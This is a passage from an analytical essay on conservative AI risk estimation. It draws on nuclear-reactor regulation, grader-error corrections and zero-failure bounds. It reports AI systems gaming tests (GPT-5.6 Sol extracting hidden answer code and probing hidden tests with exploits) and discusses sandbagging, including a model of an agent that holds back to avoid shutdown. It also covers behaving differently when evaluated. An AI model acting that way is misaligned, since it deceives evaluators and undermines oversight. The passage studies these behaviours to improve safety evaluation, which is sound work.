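| Missing scenarios | Down | The pipeline finds $15M of harm and omits a route of attack that causes another $4M. |
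| Leaked test questions | Up | A system saw 20 of 100 questions in training and solves all of them, plus 30 of the other 80. It scores 50%, but only 37.5% on questions it hadn't seen. |
| Tasks tidier than reality | Up | A system breaks into 30% of test networks, which have clear goals and no defenders, but only 10% of real ones. |
| Every actor tries | Up | The pipeline assumes that all 100 groups use AI. Only 40 do, so uplift is $2M instead of $5M. |
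| No test of social engineering | Unknown | A system could be better or worse at deceiving staff than at solving puzzles. |

The direction of an error can also depend on how the scores are used. Leaked questions raise a system's score, which normally raises the risk estimate. But if a developer estimates only how much more dangerous a new system is than an old one, and the old system saw more of the leaked questions, the leak makes the new system's advantage look too small and pushes the estimate down. A faulty grader can push scores either way, depending on whether it rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones, so testers have to measure both kinds of mistake. Weak elicitation and sandbagging push capability scores down, so testers need a separate bound on what the system can do.

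The size of an error may be impossible to state precisely. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend coarse bands, such as powers of ten, for likelihood and severity when data are scarce. The same bands would suit a register of errors. An entry such as "down, by less than a factor of ten" is useful if there is a reason for it.

The evidence column should show how good that reason is. For example, the incident data behind SaferAI's no-AI baseline mostly cover recent years, so some attackers may already have had help from AI. Murray and colleagues respond that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the puzzles in Cybench in May 2024. This is some evidence that the error is small, but a puzzle score doesn't measure how much criminals gained from asking a chatbot to write convincing emails. If they did gain, the baseline is too high and the estimate of uplift is too low.

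A pipeline can underestimate risk even if most of the errors listed in the register push its estimate up. The NRC tells its reviewers that a conservative component, such as a cautious heat-transfer formula, can't justify calling the whole evaluation model conservative, because other components may push the opposite way.

Analysts should keep both errors in the register even if they seem to cancel. The NRC's reviewers cite a computer model that predicted peak fuel temperatures well in a test of core reflooding, although it got the proportion of steam in the core wrong. Another error must have compensated, and it might not do so in a different accident.

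The NRC applied the same reasoning to mistakes that operators find after approval. Companies had asked to report only errors in the unsafe direction. The commission refused, explaining in the Federal Register that a large error in either direction casts doubt on the model as a whole. Operators must also add up the sizes of the errors, ignoring their signs. If one correction raises the calculated temperature by 40 °F and another lowers it by 30 °F, the net change is only 10 °F, but the total for reporting is 70 °F. This exceeds the 50 °F threshold, so the operator has to report within thirty days. The commission admitted that the 50 °F figure was largely a matter of judgement. An AI developer could adopt the rule with a threshold in dollars or percent.

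### Checking that the estimate moves one way only

Analysts can be wrong about the directions in their register, so they should test them by changing the inputs and rerunning the pipeline. An estimate is monotonic in an input if raising that input never lowers the estimate, whatever the other inputs are. Monotonicity makes it much easier to find a bound. Write the estimate as f(x₁, x₂, …), where each x is the true value of an input, and choose a bounding value b at or above each x. If f never falls when any input rises, then

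f(x₁, x₂, …) ≤ f(b₁, b₂, …).

If raising an input always pushes the risk estimate in the same direction, whatever the other inputs are, the estimate is monotonic in that input. When this holds for every input, one run with all of them at their bounding values is enough, provided that the structure of the pipeline is right. If the estimate falls as an input rises, the analyst uses a bounding value below the true one. Without monotonicity, the worst case may lie anywhere in the input's range.

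The simplest check changes one input at a time, and it exposes a trap in the running example. Suppose an analyst wants to be careful and raises every probability of an attack succeeding, including the probability without AI. That changes from 0.02 to 0.025. Uplift was

100 × 10 × (0.03 − 0.02) × $0.5M = $5M,

and it becomes

100 × 10 × (0.03 − 0.025) × $0.5M = $2.5M.

The supposedly cautious change halved the estimate, because the more harm would occur without AI, the less can be attributed to AI. For a conservative estimate of uplift, the analyst needs a low value for success without AI and a high value for success with it.

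Whether raising the baseline lowers uplift also depends on how the experts express AI's effect. In the calculation above, they gave a probability of success with AI, which stayed at 0.03 when the baseline rose to 0.025, so uplift fell. If they had instead said that AI makes success 1.5 times as likely, the same change would have raised the probability with AI to 0.0375, and uplift would have risen to $6.25M.

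Changing inputs one at a time can miss interactions between them. In the running example, raising the number of groups from 100 to 150 raises uplift from $5M to $7.5M, so a large number of groups looks like a safe assumption. But if AI hinders the attackers and lowers their probability of success to 0.015, uplift is −$2.5M with 100 groups and −$3.75M with 150, so assuming more groups lowers the estimate.

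Testing a low, middle and high value of each of the ten factors in SaferAI's ransomware scenario, one factor at a time, takes 21 runs. Testing every pair as well takes another 180, because there are 45 pairs and each has four combinations of low and high. Software can do this quickly, and for a simple formula it could try all 59,049 combinations of the three values. If changing a value requires new tests of the AI system or another round of expert judgement, each run takes more work, so the analyst should start with pairs of highly ranked inputs. Even if no pair shows a problem, there could still be an effect that appears only when three inputs change at once, or at values between those tested.

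### Running both cases and widening the range

When analysts can't tell which of two assumptions is worse, they can run the calculation both ways and keep the higher result. For example, after a pipe break, the pumps that circulate a reactor's coolant might seize or keep spinning freely. Appendix K in the Code of Federal Regulations requires analysts to assume that the pumps are locked if that gives the highest fuel temperature, and that they are running free otherwise.

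When analysts don't know whether AI helps or hinders an attacker, they could make a conservative estimate by calculating each affected factor with and without AI and keeping the more harmful value. In SaferAI's language-model estimates, for instance, AI tools hindered some skilled attackers. Attackers who notice this can stop using the tools, so having AI as an extra option shouldn't lower the estimated risk.

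The rule takes a lot of work to apply when many choices are unsettled, because even ten yes-or-no assumptions have 1,024 combinations. Picking the worst answer to each question separately may miss the worst combination if the assumptions interact. The ranking helps here too, because analysts can start with the assumptions that matter most.

Appendix K requires analysts to test a range of values for the discharge coefficient, which adjusts how fast water and steam escape through the break. They can't assume that the fastest leak is the worst. They must run the calculation with at least three coefficients spanning 0.6 to 1.0. If the results indicate that the fuel would get hotter at an even lower coefficient, they must extend the range until they find the maximum temperature.

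Suppose the calculated peak is 1,900 °F at 1.0, 1,980 °F at 0.8 and 2,050 °F at 0.6. The highest result is at the edge of the range, so the analyst can't tell whether the peak would keep rising at lower values. A run at 0.5 gives 2,090 °F and one at 0.4 gives 2,060 °F. The worst case is now inside the extended range, near 0.5.

The same procedure works for the criminal groups. With AI, each group can attack more targets, but it can give less care to each one:

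| Attempts per group per year | Probability of success | Yearly loss for 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.035 | $8.75M |
| 10 | 0.03 | $15M |
| 20 | 0.02 | $20M |
| 40 | 0.008 | $16M |

An analyst who tried only 5, 10 and 20 attempts would find the highest loss at 20, the end of the range, and would need to go on to 40, where the loss falls. The true peak may still lie between the values tried. If the probability of success at 30 attempts is 0.014, the loss there is $21M, so the analyst should add runs on both sides of the highest result. Extending the range to 40 doesn't rule out a second, higher peak much further out. To rule that out, the analyst needs a reason to think the loss keeps falling, such as a limit on how many victims a group can negotiate with.

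### A formula that is conservative only under some conditions

After a loss-of-coolant accident, a reactor's fuel can get so hot that a film of steam separates it from the water. Engineers estimate how quickly heat still escapes with formulas such as the one Dougall and Rohsenow published in 1963. If such a formula overestimates this rate, the calculated fuel temperature will be too low.

The Dougall-Rohsenow formula gives non-conservative predictions under some conditions. The 1988 revision of Appendix K therefore bars evaluation models approved after 17 October 1988 from using the formula under those conditions, but still allows it elsewhere. A register that simply called the formula "conservative" or "optimistic" would be wrong, so each entry has to state the conditions under which its direction holds.

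A formula that converts AI test scores into probabilities of success could have the same fault. Suppose the formula is a straight line that gives a probability of 0.03 for a system that scores 50% and 0.04 for one that scores 100%. If the true probabilities are 0.025 and 0.08, the line overestimates the risk from the weaker system and underestimates the risk from the stronger one by half. Developers who checked the line only against weaker systems would conclude that it was conservative. Appendix K guards against a similar mistake in formulas that predict when boiling stops cooling the fuel effectively, by requiring the computer program to check that conditions are within the formula's intended range. AI risk software could likewise withhold an estimate for any system that scores higher than those used to set the line.

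The NRC made an exception for evaluation models it had approved before the 1988 change. Companies could keep using the Dougall-Rohsenow formula in those models, even where it was non-conservative, until changes or corrections had lowered the calculated peak temperature by a net 50 °F or more. According to the Federal Register, one commenter wanted the formula phased out unless it was verified further. The NRC's compromise was reasonable because Appendix K as a whole had a large margin, and the 50 °F limit stopped companies from using up much of it. AI developers can't point to such a margin, so they should fix an optimistic formula when they find one.

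### How the scoring of cheating changes a capability estimate

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "50% time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for software tasks that the system completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the system cheated more than any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

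METR's standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raises the estimate to over 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

Whether it is conservative to count cheating attempts as successes or as failures depends on the hazard. If the danger is that the system could automate AI research or write malicious software, a longer time horizon means more risk, so counting them as successes is conservative. Doing so may well overestimate the system's ability, because finding an answer in hidden code doesn't show that the system could have worked it out. But counting them as failures can underestimate its ability, because a system that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly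 gets no credit for that task. For cyberattacks, some of the cheating is itself the dangerous skill, since the system found and exploited weaknesses in the software around it.

The effect of overestimating the AI system's ability reverses when the danger comes from trusting the system too much. If a hospital lets the system repair software without supervision, or a risk estimate assumes that defenders will use it to stop attacks, overestimating its ability understates the risk. A repair that cheats by passing the tests without fixing the problem leaves the hospital with broken software, so counting cheating as failure is conservative.

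Neither treatment works well for the risk that an AI system escapes its developers' control. Willingness to cheat is a warning sign for this risk, but under METR's standard method, cheating on tasks that the system could have solved honestly lowers the time horizon. A conservative pipeline needs the rate of cheating as a separate input. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence this rate, so a developer should settle the wording before the test and try several versions.

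Analysts worried about misuse can't get an upper bound by running all three treatments and keeping the highest result, which here is 270 hours. That estimate is much lower than the 11,400 hours at the top of the interval for the middle estimate. It is also far beyond what the tests can measure, since only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR warns that none of the three figures is a robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

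METR relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That is a reasonable best estimate. For a conservative estimate of misuse, the register should list the time horizon as unmeasured, with all three figures and the reason they differ. The analyst then needs a bounding value that doesn't depend on how METR scores cheating, such as the assumption that the system can do every software task in the attack scenario.

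## Testing the parts against cases with known answers

A register of errors records what analysts believe about each part of a pipeline. They can replace some of those beliefs with measurements by giving a part cases to which they already know the answer, which is called a reference test. For example, they can give an automated grader transcripts in which people have planted failures, or ask experts for figures that the analyst has and the experts don't. (AI systems with known hidden abilities provide a similar check on capability tests.)

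### What makes a reference test valid

The known answers have to come from a source other than the part being tested. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked an AI grader against people's labels of whether items recommended by AI systems were really in a catalogue. But the labelling form displayed the grader's verdict, which nudges people to agree with it, so the grader can look accurate because it influenced the labels.

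The cases also have to be new to the part. If a developer rewrites a grader's instructions until it catches 190 of 200 planted failures, the developer needs another 200 to find out how well the grader works. The NRC wants companies to run every test on the frozen version of the evaluation model that they submit for review, because even small changes can alter results that nobody expected them to affect. For an AI grader, the frozen version would include the underlying AI model, so the developer would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor updated that model.

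The cases should cover the whole domain of use, because a good average can include poor results on some kinds of cases. Suppose a grader catches 95% of failures in short transcripts and 40% in long ones. If 90% of the planted failures are in short transcripts, the grader catches 89.5% of all planted failures. If half of the real failures are in long transcripts, it catches only 67.5% of all real failures.

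Finally, analysts need to fix a pass rule beforehand, and the rule should count errors that understate risk. For example, it could require 95% confidence that the grader catches at least 80% of failures. By an exact calculation, a grader must then catch at least 170 of 200 planted failures to pass. A rule about average error would be too weak because opposite errors cancel. The catalogue grader made 24 mistakes, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, but the measured rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

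### Why reactor tests carry over to reactors

The best precedent for such tests is the separate-effects test, in which reactor engineers study one physical process by itself, such as how quickly steam carries heat away from a hot metal rod. They compare the measurements with the formula in the evaluation model to find how far off the formula is on average and how much its errors vary. NRC reviewers check that the tests cover the full range of conditions in the accident, that the software settings match those in the reactor calculation, and that the measurements are precise enough to be useful. In a 2013 review standard for the small mPower reactor, the NRC asked for new separate-effects tests only where existing knowledge and data were insufficient.

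AI developers can copy most of these rules, but they have no equivalent of the physics that connects a small test rig to a full-size reactor. Engineers describe a flow with dimensionless numbers, such as the Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity. Water behaves alike in many respects in a narrow pipe and a wide one if the Reynolds numbers match. The NRC requires companies to identify the dimensionless numbers that matter, evaluate any distortions from the smaller scale, and show that their experiments are varied enough to bracket the reactor's behavior.

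Nobody knows of a comparable number for AI. A grader may reliably notice a planted lie in a ten-page transcript, but no law predicts how well it will do with a thousand-page transcript, a more capable AI system or a lie that nobody planted. Developers can test at several lengths and levels of capability and look for a trend, though the trend may not continue. It is safer to limit the domain of use to conditions like those in the tests.

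### Correcting an automated grader

Capability and safety tests can produce more transcripts than people can read, so developers often have another AI model grade them. Testers can measure the grader's sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, with planted failures. They can measure its specificity, the share of clean transcripts it doesn't flag, with transcripts that people have checked and found clean.

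Suppose a grader flags 30 of 1,000 transcripts. In reference tests, it caught 170 of 200 planted failures, a sensitivity of 0.85, and wrongly flagged 4 of 200 clean transcripts, a specificity of 0.98. The flagged transcripts are a mixture of real failures and false alarms, so if the true failure rate is θ, the expected share of flagged transcripts is

p = 0.85 × θ + 0.02 × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI graders:

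θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.83 ≈ 1.2%.

Suppose 12 of the 1,000 transcripts contain failures. The grader catches about 10 of them and wrongly flags about 20 of the other 988, so it flags about 30 in total.

The raw rate of 3% is therefore an overestimate, but a grader's errors can also make the raw rate too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. For this grader, the raw rate is too high when fewer than about 12% of transcripts contain failures and too low when more do. If half of the transcripts contained failures, the grader would flag only 43.5% of all transcripts.

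The corrected rate of 1.2% is a best estimate, and it depends heavily on the four false alarms. If the grader had wrongly flagged six clean transcripts instead of four, the corrected rate would be zero. A corrected rate can even be negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were negative.

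A conservative bound can avoid this problem by giving no credit for false alarms. Since false alarms can only add to the flagged share, p is at least sensitivity × θ, and so

θ ≤ p / sensitivity.

The analyst then needs an upper bound on p and a lower bound on sensitivity. The exact binomial method finds the highest flagging rate at which the chance of 30 or fewer flags in 1,000 is still 5%. That rate is 4.05%. In the same way, the lowest sensitivity at which the chance of catching 170 or more of 200 is still 5% is 80.2%. The bound is

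0.0405 / 0.802 ≈ 5.0%.

The two input bounds each have 95% confidence. Because the transcripts and the planted failures are independent samples, both bounds hold with probability at least 0.95 × 0.95, so the 5.0% figure has a joint confidence of about 90%. Raising the joint confidence to 95% requires 97.5% confidence in each input, which changes the input bounds to 4.26% and 79.3% and raises the final bound to 5.4%.

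The bound is more than four times the best estimate, and most of that gap comes from ignoring false alarms. The 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend does take them into account, and for this case it runs from 0 to about 3.7%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same idea into a pass-or-fail test. To show that fewer than 5% of transcripts contain failures, they first work out how many the grader would flag if the rate were exactly 5%:

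0.02 + 0.83 × 0.05 = 6.15%.

They then subtract a margin for chance in both the main sample and the reference tests, which leaves a cut-off of 4.15%. The grader flagged 3%, so the system passes. It would fail a test of whether the rate is below 3%, because the cut-off for that claim is 2.6%. The margin uses a normal approximation, which is rough with only four false alarms, so a cautious analyst might prefer the exact bound.

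An easier way to tighten the bound is to have people read the 30 flagged transcripts. If they confirm 10 failures, the exact upper bound on the rate of confirmed failures is 1.7%, and dividing by 80.2% gives 2.1%, again with 90% joint confidence. Because this review removes the false alarms, the analyst no longer needs to know the grader's specificity.

People could also ignore the grader and read a random sample. If they found five failures in 400 of the 1,000 transcripts, the 95% bound would be 2.6%, tighter than the grader's 5.0%. Lee and colleagues found something similar when they compared seven AI judges with human voters on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two AI answers. For the same number of human labels, none of the judges gave a more precise estimate than the labels alone, though one did on an easier benchmark. An automated grader is therefore most useful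 when failures are too rare for people to find in the transcripts they have time to read.

### When a grader's measured error rates no longer apply

These corrections all assume that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate in the reference test as in use. Lee and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when the same grader judges both sets with the same instructions, even if one set contains many more failures than the other. If so, testers can plant extra failures in the reference set. Without them, a random sample of 200 transcripts with a failure rate of 1.2% would contain only two or three failures, too few to measure sensitivity.

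But planted failures may be easier to spot than natural ones, because their writers had a clear idea of what a failure looks like. If the grader catches 85% of planted failures and only 50% of natural ones, the conservative bound should be 8.1%, not 5.0%. Testers can reduce this problem by planting failures that range from blatant to subtle and using the sensitivity for the subtlest group. They can also rewrite real failures from earlier systems. Neither method proves that the next system's failures will be as easy to catch as the ones in the test.

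*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the assumption of equal judge error rates can fail even between two ordinary AI systems. The paper scores a judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. When the AI model Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it scored 0.38 on one system's answers and 0.09 on another's. The second score was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The correction for judge error divides by this score, so errors in the corrected estimate grow as the judge gets worse. In one biology comparison, using a single set of error rates for both systems made the more accurate one look clearly less accurate.

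Developers who reuse last year's error rates for a new AI system could make the same mistake. They should rerun the reference test on transcripts from each system they assess. The most worrying case for a conservative estimate is a new system whose failures are subtler than its predecessor's, because the old sensitivity would then be too high and the bound too low.

The exact bounds also assume that the transcripts are independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan-Gladen correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar comments. Comments on the same paper are related, so the researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs of comments. An AI developer whose 1,000 transcripts come from 50 tasks should likewise resample whole tasks. The researchers had checked their classifier on pairs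 that involved AI reviews, and they had to assume it was equally accurate on pairs of human reviews, which they called "plausible but untested". Most uses of planted failures rely on a similarly untested assumption, that a classifier is as accurate on real failures as on planted ones.

### What a test with no failures can show

Often a test finds no failures at all. The failure rate could still be above zero, and the number of trials limits how high it could be. If each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

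(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.299%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is approximately p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three, which gives 0.3% for 1,000 trials. Because the 3 is rounded up from 2.996, the approximation is always slightly above the exact bound at this confidence level, so it overestimates risk rather than underestimating it. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

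Under this rule, a test without failures proves little about a widely used system. A failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures in a million requests. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million requests, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. Evaluation sets usually have hundreds or thousands of queries, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, while AI systems in use may handle billions a day.

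An imperfect grader weakens the bound further. If the grader flags none of 1,000 transcripts and its sensitivity is at least 80.2%, the bound rises from 0.30% to 0.37%, with a joint confidence of 90%. Repeated prompts can weaken it much more. If a tester runs 20 prompts 50 times each and the system always responds to a given prompt the same way, the 1,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 20 independent ones, and the bound is 14%.

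The trials also have to resemble actual use, because a bound on the failure rate applies only to the kind of prompts sampled. Zero failures on a thousand harmless questions doesn't bound how often a determined attacker will succeed, since the attacker doesn't choose prompts at random.

The same arithmetic can roughly check estimates of how often attacks happen without AI. Murray and colleagues mention biological weapons as an exception to the lack of data on harm, because the absence of attacks in recent years limits how high the rate could have been. Twenty years without an attack of a given kind would give an upper bound of 3/20, or 0.15 a year. An expert estimate that put the past rate at one a year would fail this check. The bound does not apply to a future in which AI makes attacks easier.

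### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Several methods try to estimate failure rates too low for simple counting to detect. Wu and Hilton made an early attempt in 2024. According to Jones and colleagues, Wu and Hilton estimated how often an AI model would produce one specific token (a word or piece of a word) in response to artificial prompts. Producing a specific token is a much narrower behavior than giving dangerous instructions.

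Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's chance of producing a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that fails to produce one on a single try may still do so once in every 10,000 tries. They measure this probability for each query in a test set and look at how the highest value grows as the set gets larger. Under fairly general conditions, a branch of statistics called extreme value theory predicts a regular pattern in the highest values, so they fit a line to the ten highest (after a transformation) and extend it to larger sets.

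Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻³. Under the method, the exponent shrinks in size by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in queries, from 4 to 3, then to 2.25 and about 1.69. From 1,000 queries, the tester would predict that the worst query in 10,000 produces a harmful answer about once in 180 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 49.

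The team tested the method on four versions of Anthropic's Claude, using queries about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the observed value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution was too low 72% of the time and by larger amounts.

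A method that usually errs on the high side is promising, but a claim with α = 0.05 allows underestimates only 5% of the time. A developer could apply a safety factor large enough to have covered 95% of past forecasts, then check it on new behaviours. Since 28% of the forecasts missed by more than a factor of ten in either direction, the safety factor might have to be large. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, which would not hold if attackers learn from their failures.

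*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses a narrower problem, which is how often a model will give a harmful answer to one fixed query. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from that version and reduce the weight of each harmful answer according to how much less likely the original model is to give it. For example, suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate is

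(100 / 500) / 2,000 = 1 in 10,000.

Sampling the original model 500 times would probably find no failures and give an upper bound of 0.6%, which is 60 times higher. But importance sampling, which samples the unsafe version instead, can underestimate the risk. If the original model sometimes gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version almost never gives, the sample will usually miss it. A developer who wants a conservative estimate from this method should compare several unsafe versions, and check the result by sampling the original model directly on queries where failures are common enough to count.

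A third approach works through the outside of a system and needs no access to its internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of more common ones. They send a batch of prompts, keep those that produced the worst behaviour, make variations on them, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the worst 10%, and 30% of the last batch crosses the threshold for a failure, the estimated probability is

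0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003.

Eshra and colleagues applied this method to 12 AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 queries per estimate. The failures were wasteful ones, such as extremely long answers, and the prompts were strings of tokens generated from random numbers. The probabilities depended strongly on how the prompts were generated. Eshra and colleagues warn that their results don't estimate how common a behaviour is in real use, so we can't tell whether they are too high or too low as estimates of that. The results are better suited to comparing models than to supplying a figure for a risk pipeline.

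For now, the zero-failure bound is the only one of these results that is conservative by construction, provided that the trials are independent and representative and the grader misses no failures. The newer methods can show where the bound is likely to be far too high, or point to a failure that counting missed. Developers should not use them to lower the bound until someone has tested them on many failures with known rates.

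### Checking the step from test scores to probabilities

The hardest part to test is the judgement that turns a benchmark score into an attacker's chance of success, because nobody has correct answers to compare it with.

Murray and colleagues compared their nine cybersecurity experts with one another. An expert who disagrees with the group should usually be less certain, so the team measured the correlation between each expert's distance from the group average and the width of the expert's range. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Some experts far from the consensus were about as confident as those near it, but this is little evidence of which experts were right.

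Simple consistency checks found clearer problems. One expert's value for a world with AI was a third of the baseline value, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI skill. These checks are a weak kind of reference test, because the analyst can tell that some answers can't all be right without knowing the right answer.

The team also compared the human experts with its language-model estimators. For probabilities, such as the chance of completing one step of an attack, the models' estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the models' estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. These quantities are multiplied together, so if the estimates for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per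 attack are each 54% lower, the total is about a tenth as large. This helps explain why the human experts' increases in total risk were sometimes more than ten times larger than the models'.

The close match on probabilities is therefore poor evidence that language models can replace human experts in a conservative pipeline. Murray and colleagues say that total risks based on the models' estimates may be systematically too low. A human expert checked those estimates for implausible values, but this check could miss plausible values that are too low. Until there is better evidence, the analyst should use the higher human estimates where both exist. For the eight scenarios with no human panel, the analyst could multiply the models' quantities by the largest gap seen in the ransomware scenario, though nobody knows whether the gap is similar in those scenarios.

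Language models also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could do a harder task, even though it could do all the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded to how relevant the task was to the attack, or that the ranking of tasks by difficulty was wrong. A conservative fix is to replace each estimate with the highest one given for that task or any easier task.

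A better test would ask estimators questions whose answers the analyst already knows (known in expert judgement as seed questions). For a cyber pipeline, these could be about unpublished incident records, the results of new security exercises, or trials in which people attempt tasks with and without AI. Each estimator would give a figure that the true answer is unlikely to exceed, and the analyst would count how often the true answer exceeded it.

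By the zero-failure bound, an analyst needs 59 independent questions without a miss to be 95% confident that an estimator's upper limits are too low less than 5% of the time. With only 20 questions and no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as 14%. Nine experts who answer the same 20 questions don't provide 180 independent tests, because they may share mistaken beliefs. Even a perfect record would apply only to questions like those in the test. Testing language models requires extra care because their training data may have included the answers.

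In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. A pipeline that predicts what next year's systems will be able to do will therefore tend to underestimate both their capabilities and the risk. The finding is weaker evidence about SaferAI's experts, who estimated what attackers could do with an AI system of a stated skill and didn't have to predict when it would arrive. Someone can expect a new capability too late and still overestimate the damage it will do. Analysts should correct forecasts of progress upwards, or give them an early expiry date, and test judgements about harm separately.

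## Bounding what an AI system can do when tests may understate it

A test score is only a lower bound on what an AI system can do, so a conservative pipeline also needs an upper bound.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get good answers from it. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't supply a French-English dictionary. It is hard to show that a model doesn't possess a capability, because a prompt nobody has tried might work.

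To put this as a formula, let s(m) be the system's score when someone uses method m, which could be a prompt, a set of tools or a round of extra training. Attackers will use the best method they can find, so the ability that matters is

A = the highest s(m) among the methods available to attackers.

If attackers could use every method that the testers tried, the best measured score S can't exceed A. An upper bound needs a further argument that

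A ≤ S + margin,

which means that no untried method would add more than the margin. Testers can also use methods that attackers lack, in which case S may already be above A.

A confidence interval doesn't allow for the possibility that a test understates what a system can do. If a system solves 40 of 100 tasks, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 49%. That bound allows for luck in the choice of tasks, and analysts can raise it to account for grader errors, but a better way of using the system might still raise the score to 70%.

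### Why a score can be too low

The most common cause is too little elicitation, meaning testers did not do enough to draw out the model's best performance. Greenblatt and colleagues mention models that gave worse answers than they could to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. In 2024, Google researchers Glazunov and Brand raised scores on CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, up to 20-fold by letting models use tools and reason step by step.

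A system may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, either to serve its own goals or because a developer trained it to pass a safety test. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) works out when a rational agent would do this. Its simulated agent takes 50 tests and earns more points for more dangerous behaviour, but evaluators shut it down if its total reaches a threshold. Always choosing the most dangerous action would earn it 3,920 points on average. With a threshold of 1,000, the agent's best strategy is to hold back, so an agent that passes has shown at most about a quarter of its ability. The agent is more willing to hold back when it will be free for longer after the test. This is a mathematical model, so it doesn't show that any real AI system behaves this way, but it shows why a score just below a threshold is weak evidence that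 a system is safe.

Third, a system may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. This overlaps with sandbagging but needn't involve trying to hide an ability. For example, a system might take fewer risks when it suspects evaluators are watching.

Analysts should distinguish poor elicitation from sandbagging because they need different remedies. More effort should fix poor elicitation, but it may achieve nothing with a system that sandbags consistently. A system that can tell training from real use may also cooperate with the testers and then go back to its old behaviour.

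### Testing without safeguards and with enough effort

The first step is to test a version of the system that doesn't refuse requests. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that this can be difficult. Meta reported tests of its Llama 3.1 models "without guardrails", yet the models still refused some requests. Some developers teach helpfulness and refusal in the same round of training, so they have no earlier version without safeguards and must make one.

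Bowen and colleagues expect the version without safeguards to be at least as capable as the released one on topics that neither refuses. Developers can use this as a check. If the released version solves 70% of ordinary programming tasks and the version without safeguards solves only 60%, removing the safeguards has damaged the system, and its scores on dangerous tasks will probably be too low as well.

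Testers then have to decide how much effort to put in. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that Google DeepMind aims for the score that a motivated attacker could reach with a comparable amount of enhancement. They consider putting in more effort than the attacker, weighted by quality, but call this "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort for improving safety". They leave open how much effort is enough.

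A simple calculation supports part of their view. Suppose an attacker and n equally skilled test teams search independently for the best method. The attacker is as likely as any team to find it, so the attacker beats all the teams with probability

1 / (n + 1).

With a single testing team, there is a 50% chance that the attacker does better than the team. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 teams, or 1,900 if the attackers are 100 criminal groups that share what they find. Few developers could afford 1,900 teams, and the staff might prevent more harm by working on safeguards.

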